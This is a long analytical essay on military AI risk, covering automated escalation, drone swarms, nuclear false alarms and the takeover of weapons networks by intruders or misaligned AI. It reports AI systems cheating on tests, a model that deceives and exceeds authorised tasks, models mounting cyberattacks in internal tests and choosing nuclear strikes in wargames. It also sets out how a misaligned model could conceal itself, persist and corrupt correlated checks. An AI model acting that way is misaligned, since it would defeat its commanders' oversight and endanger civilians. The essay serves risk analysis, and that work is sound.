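The closest recent example of an escalation scare involved an intelligence report rather than a weapon. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, write that a report circulated through the American military during the war with Iran, falsely stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the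 military prepared to intercept the ship. Ruberry also reports that a source told CNN the episode "almost started a war".

That judgement comes from one anonymous source, and intercepting a ship need not lead to war. Still, the case fits the argument in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that escalation can start from the way software, people and incomplete information affect each other, without a machine deciding to attack. In the model's terms, software supplied the false reason for a first action. People were making the plans, so the response was slower than in a flash war, and the false report did not lead to a clash.

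### Does losing a drone provoke less retaliation?

In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared to strike Iranian sites in return, then called off the attack. He said the strike would have killed about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft, and that he stopped it ten minutes beforehand.

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had already tested this kind of restraint in war games with national security professionals. In some groups' scenario, an opponent had shot down a drone. In the others', it had shot down a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone escalated less. If that holds in real crises, replacing crews with machines would lower *k*, at least for the first few exchanges.

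However, incidents may also become more frequent if each side has less to lose in them. A government that would never send a pilot over a disputed island may send a drone, and its rival may be more willing to shoot it down. More incidents would be tolerable if *k* stayed below 1, since each would die down, but much more dangerous if even a small share of them escalated.

The restraint in both the war games and the 2019 crisis also came from people, who understood that no one had died and decided that this mattered. In a flash war, people would not be making that decision. A network will treat the loss of a drone as minor only if someone has programmed it to. Doing so would be sensible, for example by requiring a person's approval before the network retaliates for the loss of a machine, but the findings about drones do not show that armies will do it.

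### Limits set in advance

Limits set in advance let commanders influence fighting that moves too fast for them to react. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that people with the proper authority choose these limits for an autonomous system, with expert advice and without time pressure. They might forbid it to fire outside a certain area, cap the number of weapons it can use before it needs fresh approval, or make it wait a minute before attacking anything that isn't an immediate threat.

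All of these would work in the model. A cap limits the total whatever *k* is, and a delay reduces the number of responses. An army could also delay only its strikes on enemy launchers and let its missile defences keep firing to protect its soldiers. This is a good argument against the claim that speed must put war beyond human control. The delay works less well if launchers can move or fire again within a minute, because the side that waits may lose the chance to destroy them.

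Rules set in advance can also cause escalation. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders tighten their defence policies to look tough in negotiations and program the new red lines into their drones. Automated conflicts multiply and eventually grow into a war that kills almost everyone. A war on that scale would require far more than hard-coded rules, and the scenario largely ignores limits on weapons and fuel. But the beginning is believable, because software carries out a threat as soon as the stated condition is met, whereas a politician can usually back down after learning more.

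In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre also said that machines may not understand some orders that people find easy to understand. A government can tell an officer to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and trust the officer to work out what this means. Scharre later described how a Soviet officer dismissed a false missile alarm in 1983. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, suggested that language models might handle such a moment better than software with hard-coded rules, because developers can train them to be cautious and consider the stakes. She may be right that a modern model could recognise an ambiguous situation, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that no method exists to verify that an advanced model will not make a catastrophic choice to escalate, and some models have made such choices in simulated crises.

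Automation can also give leaders more time to decide what a launch means, if software detects it sooner or reports it more reliably. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which Scharre co-wrote, adds that automation could help communications survive an attack, so that an order to stop is more likely to arrive. It also warns that faster forces would pressure their opponents to speed up too.

### Testing two networks together

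Testing each network separately cannot show whether a conflict between them would escalate, because *k* depends on both sides. A drone that passes every trial against a scripted opponent may still behave badly against one that reacts to it.

Researchers have begun to simulate several military decision-makers at once. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses language models as the decision-makers and runs each scenario over many turns, because testing a single decision can miss dangers that build up through interaction. The study was designed to measure whether the models choose unlawful or morally harmful targets. It does not run two working weapons networks against each other at full speed, so its results can't show whether a real exchange would escalate or die down.

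An army could run a more direct test without an enemy's cooperation by simulating its own network against an identical copy, giving one of them a false alarm, and counting the responses. If the responses escalated, the army would know that its own rules could turn a false alarm into a battle. A lack of escalation would prove little, because a real opponent would use different software.

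## Could an AI system or an intruder turn the network against its owners?

In a flash war, each network does what its commanders programmed it to do, but in a takeover an AI system or an intruder directs it. A misaligned AI system that the armed forces installed themselves could act against its commanders, or a hostile state or a program that has escaped its makers' control could break in. An enemy has plenty of reasons to attack but must first get into the network. An AI system installed there already has some access, though it may have no reason to attack anyone.

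### What cheating says about a model's aims

To turn weapons against its commanders, a misaligned system would need aims that differed from theirs in a way that made weapons useful to it. It would also need access to those weapons, either directly or through people who trust its output. Its behaviour would have to go unnoticed until it could do serious harm, and it would then have to survive people's attempts to remove it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists similar conditions and rightly warns that evidence for one does not necessarily show that all of them could be met.

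Plenty of evidence shows that models do things their users don't want. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the results of 25 test scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8 per cent.

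A model cheats when it gets a task marked as done without doing it as asked, for example by altering a test that its code keeps failing. Developers train models partly by rewarding output that passes a check, and a shortcut that passes can earn the same reward as honest work. Training can therefore teach a model to cheat without giving it any goal beyond the task. To set out to seize weapons, a model would need a goal that outlasted the task, a way for weapons to serve that goal, and a plan it could follow for a long time without giving itself away. A high cheating rate is weak evidence for any of these. The two Google models' cheating rates also differ almost eightfold, which suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a developer builds a particular model and is not a drive that all capable models share.

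Cheating could still do harm in a targeting system. A model required to confirm each target against two independent sources might consult only one and report that it had consulted both. The officer would then approve the strike based on a false report, which is a form of empty approval. Nobody knows whether the models' cheating rates would carry over to targeting, but if they did, GPT-6.2 Astra would make eight such reports per 1,000 targets and Gemini 4 Neon would make 80.

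The faults that led OpenAI to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra are closer to what a takeover would need. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) quotes safety chief Saachi Jain as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A model that exceeds its authority and hides it defeats the checks that a commander would rely on. But OpenAI's tests caught the problem and the company held the model back, which shows that developers can find such faults before release, though not how many they miss.

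People can also disagree about whether an incident reveals a model's aims. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" in August. The rating covers hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic cited recent security incidents, including a disclosure that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that the company had told Congress that misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained hacking by Claude, and had later backed away from that explanation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

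The answer affects the remedy, because engineers can correct a badly configured test, but a misaligned aim would probably show up again elsewhere. It has less bearing on whether the model is safe to connect to weapons, because armies misconfigure software too.

### Access, concealment and persistence

Current military systems meet the access condition least well. People still give the orders in Maven, so a model inside it could at most influence what they attack. The Pentagon's Agent Network project could eventually give AI more direct access, and the Army's Next Generation Command and Control already connects software to guns. *‘It’s about lethal formations’* (Heininger, 2025) describes the 4th Infantry Division's first live-fire training missions with a prototype of the Army system in September 2025. Soldiers still operated the howitzers, so a false order would have had to get past them.

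METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that these agents plausibly had the "ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This is a serious finding about AI companies, where agents do much of the engineering. But starting a minimal deployment is far less than taking command of an army's weapons, and a classified headquarters is a different environment from an AI company.

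In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026 (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

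The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, however, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their reasoning still matters more than the "low" rating. If the risk is low mainly because models cannot yet do enough damage, it will rise as models improve unless the safeguards improve too.

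Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong covert abilities and are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. If such misalignment did exist, the report judges catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour in tests a poor guide to behaviour in use.

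Much of this assessment concerns models used inside Anthropic, where the company can monitor them. An army that runs a model on a classified network would have to do much of the monitoring itself, and the Pentagon's division for responsible AI has been understaffed. The Pentagon has also barred Anthropic, so even a sound assessment of Claude would be little evidence about the models replacing it.

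Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have made more alarming claims. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests. These employees have better access to the evidence than outsiders, but their opinions are not test results, and some insiders thought the problem was fixable. Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models starts from public release, so it would not by itself bring an unreleased model into a headquarters.

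It would be hard for an AI system to keep running on a military network after people had discovered it. Large models need specialised servers, and secure computing power is already scarce at the Pentagon. An unauthorised copy would compete with authorised work for that computing power, which would make it easier to notice, and technicians can disconnect the server it runs on.

However, a commander might keep a suspect model running because a headquarters that has given up most of its targeting staff can't easily return to manual work in the middle of a war. President Trump's June order protects the armed forces from a supplier that changes its mind, but it also prevents suppliers from stopping a faulty model. No public evidence shows a model meeting all four conditions on any military network.

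### How one breach can reach many systems

A human intruder already has hostile aims and mainly needs access, which is easier to get when systems are linked. Suppose ten military systems each have a 5 per cent chance of a breach in a given year, and an attacker wants the one that sends orders to the artillery. If the systems are separate, the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of reaching it. If they are linked so that one breach opens them all, and breaches are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The attacker can also start with the weakest system, so strong protection around the artillery system no longer helps much.

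In practice, access to one linked system seldom gives access to all the others. Links also help defenders, who can monitor the whole network from one place and repair a shared flaw everywhere at once. But Fortune (2016) reported that the Pentagon's testing office had found continuing vulnerabilities in an Army communications network called WIN-T Increment 2, and had warned of a risk to the entire defence network because so many systems were interconnected.

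An internal Army memo of 5 September 2025 contained a similar warning about Next Generation Command and Control, a prototype command system that a team led by the weapons maker Anduril was building with Palantir, Microsoft and others. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) carries Reuters' account of the memo, which was written by Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer at Army headquarters. According to Chiulli, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, and the system did not log what they did. The Army had not checked the security of some outside companies' applications. One of these had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more had over 200 vulnerabilities each that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the platform as very high risk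 because of the likelihood of an enemy gaining "persistent undetectable access".

Flaws like these would help a misaligned AI system as well as a foreign spy. When every account has access to everything, an intruder needs only one stolen password, and an AI agent working under a clerk's account can reach everything a general can. Without logs, investigators might never learn which entries an intruder had changed. The 4th Infantry Division was using the prototype in its live-fire exercise eleven days after the date on the memo, so the insecure software was already connected to real guns, though on a training range.

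The Army replied that it had dealt with the problems. Leonel Garciga, its chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for finding and reducing vulnerabilities. Collins (2025) reports that the Army had identified and resolved the risks, but in a later interview carried by The Sunday Guardian, Garciga thought one application still had problems. Anduril called the findings an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Since then the Army has added more checks. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) quotes officials saying that security teams scan new software continuously, that every application goes through code scans and technical reviews, and that Army Cyber Command has assessed the network's defences alongside the trials.

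This reply is plausible. Armies review prototypes to find flaws, and engineers know how to restrict accounts and keep logs. But almost all the evidence for the repairs comes from the organisations that made them. GAO noted in August 2026 that Army testers still listed a review of system vulnerabilities as a subject for future trials. In October the Army awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend the network to more units, starting with I Corps, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026).

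### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

Even a network with well-run accounts relies on cryptography. Encryption hides messages from the enemy, and digital signatures show who sent them. An intruder who could forge a signature might be able to send a launcher an order that appeared to come from its commander.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company to flaws in certain cryptographic methods now used to secure internet traffic. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics, they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027,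 instead of several years from now.

Official assessments of the encryption flaws differ in tone. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two American notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA, writing on its own, described the discoveries as a "significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive data. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

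These statements may be compatible. A weakness that only a few well-equipped states could use would not threaten most people, but it would worry an agency that protects military secrets from those states. The NSA has urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to the new standards. The change will probably take armed forces longer than software companies, because they also have to update radios, satellites and weapons that have been in service for decades.

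The announcement weakens a common assumption among defenders of linked networks that an attacker has to find a separate flaw in each system. A mathematical weakness affects every system that uses the same method, however carefully its operators manage it. The announcement is not evidence that anyone can forge orders to American weapons. Nobody outside a small group knows which methods are weak, and an attacker who broke one would still need a way to get messages into a protected network. But Anthropic and OpenAI also pointed out that other countries have AI laboratories, so rivals could make the same discovery and keep it secret.

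### A hostile program without an operator

The intruder could itself be an AI program. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that states will build AI programs that plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves, and might then lose control of them. They compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident, because a drone that escapes control soon needs fuel, ammunition and repairs. Software can copy itself and keep operating without these supplies.

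Dubber and Lazar expect governments to release such programs before testing them properly. Threatening an enemy's power and water gives a state leverage, and a program that retaliates even after its government has fallen could appeal to small countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. In 2025, Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had fielded a fully autonomous version, and they thought the technology was weakest at deciding what to do once inside a network. That weakness has probably shrunk since. An Anthropic model called Mythos Preview could find severe software flaws automatically, according to SC Media, and the company has since built more capable models.

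Their argument is strongest for civilian infrastructure, where an attack on software can be enough to cause damage. It applies less well to a takeover of weapons, because a program that seized an army's launchers could copy itself many times but would still be limited to the army's ammunition. Dubber and Lazar also note that nuclear-armed states have indicated that they want to keep AI out of launch decisions, which makes the deadliest version of a takeover less likely for now.

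### One model in many jobs

A headquarters could use one language model to summarise intelligence, rank targets, draft orders and check the results for errors. This saves money and training, but a fault in that model can affect all these jobs at once.

Having one program check another helps less when both tend to make the same mistakes. If two programs each miss 10 per cent of wrong targets and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same wrong target 1 per cent of the time. If the same model does both jobs and makes the same mistakes each time, the second check adds nothing and the rate stays at 10 per cent. For two programs that each miss a share *p*, with a correlation of *r* between their misses, the chance that both miss is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.5, that chance is 5.5 per cent, so the second check provides half the benefit it would if the misses were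 unrelated.

Accidental errors would be scattered across different targets, but an intruder who tampered with a shared model, or a misaligned model that recognised its own kind of output, could corrupt both the recommendation and the check on it. If the two agreed, an officer would have more reason to trust a result that was less likely to be right. Central Command's new software checks on intelligence, introduced after Minab, would be most useful if they did not rely on the model that recommends targets. Neither the command nor Palantir has said whether they rely on it.

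The Army may extend the problem to its security testing. It wants advanced AI models to help test software that companies offer it, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). These models could find flaws that overworked reviewers would miss, and the Army should use them. But companies increasingly write software with AI as well, and a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Using one developer's model to write the code and another's to test it would reduce this danger but not remove it, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

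Shared data can cause the same problem even without a shared model. GAO describes a common data layer that feeds the applications in the Army's new network. If an intruder puts a false position into that layer, all the applications that use that position may repeat the error, even if their software differs.

### Defences, and what attackers want

Keeping networks separate is the oldest defence. An army can let intelligence flow into a targeting system without letting that system send orders to weapons, so an intruder in the targeting system cannot fire them. But commanders are linking their systems precisely to remove such gaps, and the Minab case showed that a gap can block a correction as well as an attack. One-way data links are a reasonable compromise for some jobs, but they don't suit a network that is supposed to send orders within seconds.

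Narrow permissions slow the network less. A program that summarises reports doesn't need to edit the target list, and a program that ranks targets doesn't need to send orders. These limits would contain a misaligned model and an intruder equally well, even if nobody had detected the misalignment or the break-in. They are harder to apply to AI agents, because planning and carrying out a long task requires access to many systems. Each permission makes an agent more useful but also increases the damage it could do.

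Buying from several suppliers helps with the shared-model problem, but the Army has moved toward a single version of its data layer. It had tested versions from Anduril and Lockheed Martin side by side. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the common version, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, and gave Lockheed a supporting role, according to DefenseScoop. A single version is easier to maintain and lets units share data. Using several suppliers also carries risks, since the flawed applications in Chiulli's memo came from outside companies and each additional supplier gives the Army more code to check.

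Attackers' own interests may offer more protection than any of these measures. A state that has broken into an enemy's targeting network can read its plans, perhaps for years. If it uses that access to fire the enemy's weapons, it reveals the breach, invites retaliation and probably loses the access within hours. In peacetime, the access is therefore more useful for spying. In wartime, blanking the enemy's screens or quietly corrupting its maps would often be more useful than trying to command its guns, whose crews may notice that something is wrong.

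This argument does not cover every intruder. A third country might want two rivals to fight each other, a faction trying to seize power at home could begin with valid passwords, and a rogue program would have no long-term espionage to protect. These attackers could also plant a believable false report, which is easier than taking command of weapons and may make doing so unnecessary. During the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a ship because a chatbot had made a mistake about its cargo, although nobody had broken into any system.

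## How could such a failure kill millions of people?

If a network fails or falls into the wrong hands, the damage it can do is limited by the weapons it can reach. The imagined exchange of 2,000 missiles between two automated forces would kill about 200,000 people, and strikes based on a faulty target list kill people one building at a time. Killing ten million people would take either tens of millions of small weapons or a few dozen nuclear ones. The nuclear route is more plausible, although no government has said it would let AI launch nuclear weapons.

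### Swarms of armed drones

The non-nuclear scenario centres on small autonomous drones that each carry a little explosive, recognise a person and fly into them. A remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, but a few people could release a million autonomous ones. The number of deaths would therefore depend on how many drones someone could build and deliver, and hardly at all on how many people were willing to kill. Some campaigners call such swarms weapons of mass destruction for this reason.

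In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke cite Anthony Aguirre's estimate of what a lethal drone swarm would cost. He assumes that a drone costs $100, that half of them fail, and that delivery doubles the price. Each death would then cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. An American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million, and estimates for a single North Korean warhead run from $18 million to $53 million. On cost alone, a state that already has nuclear weapons would gain little from a swarm. A swarm might appeal more to a state without nuclear weapons, because drones don't require uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely.

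At $400 per death, killing 10 million people would cost $4 billion, which a rich country could afford. The Pentagon requested more than half that amount for Maven and a related system for 2027. Getting enough drones would be a bigger obstacle. If each successful drone kills one person, the number needed is the number of deaths divided by the share of drones that succeed.

| Share of drones that kill someone | Drones needed for 1 million deaths | Drones needed for 10 million deaths |
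|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 million | 20 million |
| 20% | 5 million | 50 million |
| 5% | 20 million | 200 million |

Maas and colleagues cite sales of about 5 million consumer drones worldwide in 2020 and a forecast of 9.6 million for 2030. They also cite a 2019 forecast that armed forces would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete, as Ukraine and Russia now build small attack drones by the million. If a state stockpiled 5 million of them and each drone that succeeded killed one person, 2.5 million people would die if half succeeded, or 1 million if a fifth did. Either toll would meet Maas and colleagues' threshold for a global catastrophe, one million deaths, if the deaths occurred in several regions, but both are well short of 10 million.

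Nobody knows which success rate is realistic. Aguirre's 50 per cent is an assumption, and hit rates from the front in Ukraine would be a poor substitute because soldiers there have jammers, nets and trenches, which most city dwellers lack. But civilians can go indoors, and a drone with a charge small enough to kill one person can't get through a brick wall. The first few minutes of an attack, before people take shelter, would probably be much deadlier than the next hour.

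Small drones also have short ranges, so someone would have to bring them close to their victims. At 1,000 drones per lorry, 20 million drones would fill 20,000 lorries. Maas and colleagues doubt that terrorists could prepare a global attack unnoticed. They also think insect-sized drones, which would be easier to make and move in huge numbers, will lack the power and payload to do much beyond reconnaissance. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn, whom they quote, believes swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not most larger nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future.

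That conclusion is even stronger for an accident or a takeover. A government planning mass murder could spend years building and positioning its drones, but a software fault can only misdirect drones that someone has already armed, charged and placed within range of a crowd. Armies keep most of their drones in warehouses. If a bad update turned 50,000 airborne drones against civilians and half of them each killed one person, 25,000 people would die.

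The arithmetic leaves out ways one drone could kill many people. Drones could spray a chemical or biological agent, although the agent would then cause most of the deaths. They could damage nuclear power plants, ports or electricity grids, and many more people might later die of hunger and disease. A regime could also use them against its own population for years, a possibility that Maas and colleagues think researchers have neglected. These cases deserve more study, but the last is not a loss of control, because the regime would still be directing its weapons.

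### From conventional war to nuclear war

Relatively few nuclear attacks could kill millions of people. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 140,000 people, so about 71 attacks as deadly would kill 10 million, and the United States and Russia each have thousands of warheads. American planners estimated that their 1962 war plan would kill 285 million people in the target countries. According to some climate scientists, smoke from 100 bombs dropped on cities could cut American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20 to 40 per cent for about five years and put as many as 2 billion people at risk of starvation. Other researchers dispute those models, but the direct deaths alone would make a large nuclear war a catastrophe.

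Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely, only one of which gives AI a role in the launch decision. The other five affect what leaders believe, how long they have to decide, and how safe they think their own weapons are. A failure in a conventional network could contribute in several of these ways.

A failure in conventional weapons networks that starts or worsens a war could make a nuclear false alarm far more dangerous, because officials would be more likely to believe it. As an invented example, suppose a warning system detects every real nuclear attack and also raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. In peacetime, officials might put the chance of an attack on any given night at one in a million. If the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is then only about one in 1,000. If the two countries are already at war and officials put the chance of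 a nuclear attack that night at one in 100, they should be about 91 per cent sure that the alarm is real, even though the warning system has not changed.

Shared sensors create a more direct connection. American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also detect conventional ones, so their data is useful to both nuclear and conventional commanders. Warning officers guard against errors by looking for confirmation from a different kind of sensor. For example, a satellite detects the heat of a missile's engine, while a ground radar detects the missile itself. If software combines these feeds before anyone examines them separately, one mistaken track could appear on several screens and look like several independent reports.

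An attack on command systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces could also be mistaken for the start of a nuclear strike. An army at war wants to destroy the enemy's radars and communications, but some of those sites may also warn the enemy's leaders of a nuclear attack or carry their orders to nuclear forces. Targeting software could easily miss this second role, because a radar looks the same whatever its data is used for. As in Minab, the image could be accurate but the label wrong about what the building does. Mobile launchers raise the same difficulty in China, which has weapons on land and at sea that can serve in either a conventional or a nuclear role. The risk is smaller in Britain, whose nuclear command system does not support conventional operations.

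Two recent attacks give sceptics some support. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a radar at Armavir in Russia's system for detecting nuclear missiles, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones hidden in lorries attacked Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons either time. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had little reason to fear that it would follow with a nuclear strike. If the United States had made the same attacks, Russian leaders would have found them much harder to interpret.

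Finally, leaders may have less time to work out what is happening. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, says they have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response. He argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, can cut this to less than ten. Time pressure is much worse for a government that fears losing its whole arsenal. One whose submarines would survive an attack can wait for the missiles to land and still retaliate. Maas and colleagues warn that cheap autonomous naval drones could make submarines easier to track, which would weaken that reason for waiting even if the drones worked as intended.

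### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the bunker that received the data, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Relations with the United States were very poor, partly because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board.

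Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and he did not fully trust the satellites, which were new. Ground radars never detected any missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

Popular accounts probably exaggerate when, as they often do, they credit Petrov with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war. He had no power to launch anything, and the officers above him might also have doubted the warning or waited for the radars. But his judgement drew on an idea of what an American attack would look like, which the system's reliability rating left out. Software could include a rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike, but only if someone thought of it beforehand.

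The incident also shows how the dangers described above could combine. In peacetime, officials can identify a false satellite warning within minutes if radar shows no incoming missiles. If a conventional attack had already destroyed the radars, they couldn't make that check, and the attack would give them good reason to believe the warning.

### Perimeter and promises of human control

In the 1980s the Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it could launch the surviving arsenal almost automatically, with only a few human operators involved. On most accounts, those officers sat in a protected bunker and would have fired rockets that broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

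Perimeter had a reasonable purpose. A leader who fears that an attack will kill everyone able to order retaliation has a strong incentive to launch at the first warning. Perimeter was designed to retaliate even if the leadership died, so it gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait. But it also made the state rely on sensors and communications links when both were most likely to fail. A conventional attack that cut the links to Moscow would have met one of the system's conditions.

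Some American defence commentators have called for an AI version of Dead Hand, but Maas and colleagues report that senior officials have ruled out removing people from nuclear decisions. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have committed in some form to human control over nuclear use.

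In the best-known commitment, made in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Singer describes this as an agreement that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. The statement was valuable, but it had no means of verification and covered only the decision itself. A military could comply fully with it while using AI to detect missiles, label radar stations and summarise the intelligence that the president reads.

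Similarly, Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI cannot repeal it. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration had gone further than the Lima statement by promising human involvement in steps critical to informing the president's decision as well as in carrying it out. That wording comes closer to addressing the real problem, because a person can make the final choice freely and still rely on false information.

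### Language models in simulated crises

Since AI may help produce that picture, researchers have tested how language models behave in imaginary crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run an invented country for 14 turns. On each turn, a copy could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. They tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

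GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took a nuclear action, and GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in at most about 0.2 per cent of their actions. The rate was about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, which had not gone through the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. One of its justifications ended "We have it! Let's use it." All five models showed some escalation, and in every scenario they built up their armed forces. These models are now obsolete, so the study is mainly useful as a baseline.

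*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, made headlines in February 2026. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

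At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited military targets, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played against itself. Escalation reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, once, on the fourth turn of its game. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action, and a feature that simulates accidents raised it to the top of the scale. That feature can raise any nuclear-level action by up to three steps, so some of the tactical strikes may also have been accidents.

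No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. When one side used nuclear weapons or threatened to, its opponent backed down only about a quarter of the time. Deadlines also seemed to make nuclear use more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

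The rules of the game help to explain the results. The side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory, and a large enough gain wins the game outright. Threats to destroy cities have only limited effect on territory until someone has used a nuclear weapon. Civilian deaths don't count in deciding who wins. One briefing includes a warning that the enemy is about to launch and the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". Another mentions the taboo against nuclear use, followed by the advice that "all options must be considered". A model playing to win under these rules has good reason to use nuclear weapons, and a concession mostly brings it closer to defeat.

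The 95 per cent figure is also a share of games, not of individual choices, although Singer's summary of the study implies that models chose nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, so the two sides together made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one.

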